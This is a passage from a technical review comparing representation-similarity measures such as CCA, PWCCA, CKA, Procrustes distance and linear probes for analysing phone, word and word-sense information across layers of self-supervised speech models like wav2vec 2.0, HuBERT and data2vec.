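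$$\rho_1 \ge \max_k \max_a \; \mathrm{corr}\big(a^\top x,\; \mathbf{1}[y=k]\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 if the phone is $k$ and 0 otherwise. The highest correlation is therefore at least as high as that of the best detector for the easiest phone. A layer that could pick out "s" and nothing else would do well. For word senses, the highest correlation follows the same curve as the other versions, probably because a category such as "group" covers many words that sound nothing alike.

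Pasad recommends PWCCA or the plain mean, since neither requires choosing a variance threshold or a number of directions. The nine similar curves are not independent confirmations, because the plain mean, the partial means and PWCCA all combine the same canonical correlations, and SVCCA differs only in dropping some directions first.

Pasad also found that PWCCA curves had the same shape with and without cross-validation, and suggested that cross-validation may be unnecessary. Skipping it is reasonable for finding a peak within one model, but riskier for comparing the heights of a Base and a Large curve, because the chance correlation depends on a layer's width.

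### Low scores and impossible ones

CKA never exceeded 0.4 for phones or words, or 0.2 for word senses, and its curves often differed from those of CCA, mutual information or both. A layer can score this low and still hold a lot of phonetic information. Suppose that half of a layer's variance comes from 39 equally common phones, all equally far apart, and the other half from a single unrelated direction, such as the recording level. A linear map could then recover the phones perfectly, but CKA would be only 0.16. Still, with such a narrow range of scores, an analyst cannot tell which ones to treat as high.

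Procrustes distance gave plausible curves for phones and words but failed on word senses. After conversion to a similarity, its scores were close to zero in every layer, and some were negative. Pasad suggests numerical instability or a mismatch between the representations but doesn't settle on a cause. A mismatch alone cannot produce negative scores, because with both views scaled to the same total size, the converted score is the Procrustes overlap, a sum of singular values, which are never negative. At least part of the failure must therefore come from the computation, so the failure is weak evidence against the measure itself.

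Procrustes distance was the fastest measure to compute. The table gives the time for one run on layer 1 of wav2vec 2.0 Base, using a CPU.

| Measure | Phones | Words | Word senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 2.4 s |
| Linear CKA | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 7.7 s |
| PWCCA | 1.4 s | 4.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Discrete mutual information | 6.6 s | 129 s | – |
| Linear classification | 10.9 s | 85 s | – |

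On a GPU, linear classification took less than 2 seconds for either phones or words, so its speed disadvantage depends on the hardware. These times exclude repeated runs for cross-validation and for tuning settings such as the learning rate. PWCCA needs fewer of these runs than a classifier does.

### Disagreement over data2vec

All the measures gave similar curves for word identity in wav2vec 2.0 Base, but the curves differed for phones in data2vec Base. There, CCA and linear classification showed two peaks, the second deep in the network, while mutual information, CKA and Procrustes distance peaked at layer 4 and then declined.

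Mutual information is the only one of these measures that can detect nonlinear structure, but nonlinearity probably doesn't explain the split, because linear CKA and Procrustes distance gave the same result as mutual information. All three give more weight to high-variance directions than CCA and linear classification do. The simplest explanation is that the deeper layers of data2vec still encode phones, but in directions that account for little of the variance.

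In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) found a similar split. They trained a wav2vec 2.0 model on 831 hours of Dutch and compared it with English and multilingual models of the same design. The Dutch model had a clear advantage on linear probes for 37 Dutch phones and on clustering after linear discriminant analysis, which picks the directions that best separate the phones.

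The advantage was less clear when de Heer Kloots and colleagues clustered the phones along the 36 directions of highest variance or used an ABX test. In an ABX test, A and X are examples of the same phone, B is an example of a different one, and the model is right if A is closer to X than to B. They suggest that the Dutch-specific phonetic information occupies a small subspace that can be extracted with a linear map but has little effect on overall distances. For words, the advantage appeared with and without a fitted map.

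After fine-tuning for speech recognition, the Dutch model had a word error rate of 10.4% on read speech, compared with 12.7% for the multilingual model and 21.5% for the English one. This agrees with the fitted measures. However, language may not be the only reason for the Dutch model's lower error rate, since about two thirds of its training audio came from the same corpus as this test.

Linear classification accuracy stayed high over a wider range of layers than CCA did. For words in data2vec, it was nearly perfect in most layers, unlike any other measure. Pasad attributes this to the classifier being trained to separate the classes, whereas CCA measures how well two whole sets of vectors line up. Accuracy also saturates sooner than the canonical correlations do, which probably contributes.

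Two linear probes can give different results if their setups differ. *InsideSSL* trained linear phone probes on individual frames, with labels from an automatic phone recogniser. Its probe for data2vec peaked at layer 4, like Pasad's mutual information but unlike Pasad's linear classifier, which used averaged segments. Its probe for HuBERT peaked at layers 7–8, whereas Pasad's CCA curves for phones peaked in the last layers. The unit of speech and the source of the labels may therefore matter as much as the measure.

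### Which scores track task performance

Pasad also compared the scores with how well each frozen layer worked for phone recognition, speech recognition, intent classification and identifying the scenario of a spoken request. The comparison pooled about 70 layers from all six models. PWCCA and linear classification always correlated better with task performance than CKA and mutual information did.

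- **PWCCA** rose gradually with task performance, even between layers of different models. The main exception was its phone score, which did less well because of data2vec.
- **Linear classification** worked well within most single models. Across models, many layers had equally high accuracy but different task performance.
- **CKA** often ranked the layers correctly, so its Spearman correlations were high. But layers that performed about equally well had very different CKA scores, which kept the Pearson correlations low. HuBERT Base was an exception, with CKA scores that tracked performance well.
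- **Mutual information** did not correlate reliably with performance. Pasad suspects that sorting the vectors into clusters distorts the curves.

These results support Pasad's recommendation of PWCCA, as does the mean rank correlation of 0.90 for CCA word scores described earlier. However, the choice of tasks favours measures that fit a linear map, because the systems for phone recognition and both classification tasks put only a linear layer on top of the frozen representations. Only the speech recogniser used a larger network. A measure of linear accessibility should predict how well a linear layer performs, but the ranking of the measures could change with more powerful task systems.

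### Comparing networks with each other

When researchers compare speech networks with each other instead of with labels, CCA and CKA have mostly led to the same broad conclusions. In the study by Chung and colleagues, for example, the training objective had a strong effect under both measures and on two corpora. Among models with the same objective, whether a network processed speech in one direction or both mattered more than whether it was recurrent or a transformer.

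They also retrained four models on about 6,000 hours of speech and compared them with the versions trained on about 1,000 hours. APC is trained to predict a future frame, MPC to fill in masked frames, and CPC to distinguish the true future frame from distractors.

| Model | CKA between the two versions | Phone error rate | Speaker error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| APC | 0.923 | 33.2% → 31.9% | 8.6% → 8.1% |
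| MPC | 0.925 | 33.0% → 31.8% | 8.9% → 7.8% |
| CPC, distractors from many speakers | 0.837 | 34.9% → 33.0% | 8.6% → 6.8% |
| CPC, distractors from the same utterance | 0.861 | 32.8% → 28.1% | 40.6% → 40.5% |

The CPC model with distractors from many speakers changed most according to CKA, but the CPC model with distractors from the same utterance improved much more on phones. A similarity score measures how much a representation has changed, not whether the change is useful or which information it affects. The last column shows that the same-utterance model learned little about speakers, because the speaker's voice cannot help it choose between the distractors.

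*Speech Representation Analysis based on Inter- and Intra-Model Similarities* (2024) compared wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT using more than 700,000 frames. One of its measures matches each neuron in a layer with the single neuron in another layer that correlates with it most. By this measure, the two models had little in common. They were quite similar by a second measure, which predicts each neuron from a weighted sum of all the neurons in the other layer, and also by PWCCA and SVCCA. The two models therefore seem to contain much of the same information but distribute it differently over their neurons, which is the situation CCA was meant to handle.

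The study also compared attention weights, which determine how much each frame takes from the others, but describes that comparison as unreliable and hard to interpret. It attributes the large difference between the two models' final layers to the training objective. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* casts doubt on that explanation, since swapping the loss made little difference. None of the similarity measures could identify the cause of the difference between the final layers, although all of them could detect it.

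CCA and CKA differed more in a study by Ollerenshaw and colleagues, who followed supervised convolutional, LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and transformer recognisers during training on 300 hours of telephone speech. In a convolutional network, SVCCA showed the first three layers settling at epoch 17 and the deeper ones slightly later. CKA showed a similar order, but with spikes in layer 6. In the transformer, the deeper layers had not settled smoothly after 80 epochs, which was easier to see with CKA.

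Ollerenshaw and colleagues prefer CKA because SVCCA discards directions and weights the remaining ones equally. But they computed the scores from only 100 frames of speech, while a transformer layer usually has several hundred features. With so few frames, both measures can be high even for unrelated layers. The spikes in the CKA scores may reflect real instability, but this experiment cannot establish that they do.

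### Untrained networks as a control

Two networks that process the same recording will have something in common even if neither has been trained. To measure how much this matters, *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) compared three trained speech networks with untrained copies. It used linear classifiers and representational similarity analysis (RSA) on both single frames and averages over whole utterances.

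On single frames, a linear classifier sometimes recovered phones from untrained recurrent networks nearly as well as from trained ones. A recurrent network mixes in the preceding frames even with random weights, and this context can make phones easier to classify. Accuracy increased with depth in the untrained recurrent networks but not in the untrained transformer. If Chrupała and colleagues had used only the single-frame classifier, they would have concluded that training had little effect on how the recurrent networks encode phones. On whole utterances, both methods clearly separated trained from untrained networks.

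RSA on single frames gave low scores for both trained and untrained networks. Chrupała and colleagues suggest that this is because most pairs of frames have different phones. With 39 equally common phones, only one pair in 39 would match. Even if matching pairs were on average two standard deviations more similar than the others, the correlation would be only about 0.30. CKA with one-hot labels also depends on the contrast between matching and non-matching pairs, which is another reason its phone scores are low.

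### What agreement between linear measures proves

In the product example, CCA, linear CKA, Procrustes overlap and an ordinary linear probe all miss the label, even though the layer contains information about it. Agreement between linear measures can only rule out explanations that depend on how the measures differ. If CCA and CKA peak at the same layer, for example, the peak probably does not depend on how much weight the high-variance directions receive.

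Mutual information, which does not assume linearity, gave much the same curve as CCA for words in wav2vec 2.0 Base. This is stronger evidence than agreement between linear measures, because it makes it less likely that the curve only reflects what a linear map can find. But the mutual information estimate relies on k-means, which can miss low-variance directions. All of Pasad's measures also used the same kind of averaged segments from the same corpus, so an error in the word boundaries would affect every curve.

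Measures that don't use labels avoid that problem. *InsideSSL* calculated the entropy of each layer's variance, which is high when the variance is spread over many directions. In the top layers of wav2vec 2.0 Base, entropy falls nearly to the level of a mel spectrogram, and the CCA scores for phones and words also drop. Across models, however, entropy's correlation with probe accuracy was only −0.46 for phones, compared with 0.77 for pitch and 0.84 for speaker identity. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) cites a related result for HuBERT, in which the effective number of dimensions correlated with task performance but could not predict the best layer.

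*InsideSSL* also compared layers using nonlinear decoders. For each layer, the researchers trained a six-layer transformer to generate a mel spectrogram from that layer's vectors, then tested it on every other layer without retraining. In wav2vec 2.0 Base, layers 1–10 were largely interchangeable, with speech-content scores above 0.80 on a measure that compares the generated speech with the original. This interchangeability ended sharply at layer 11, close to where the linear measures also change. Decoders trained on deep layers worked well on earlier ones, but not the reverse. The plain CCA mean and CKA cannot show this asymmetry because they give the same score whichever layer comes first. Since the decoders were not retrained, the break at layer 11 could mean either that the layer has less speech content or that it stores the same content in different directions, which would not affect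 CCA scores.
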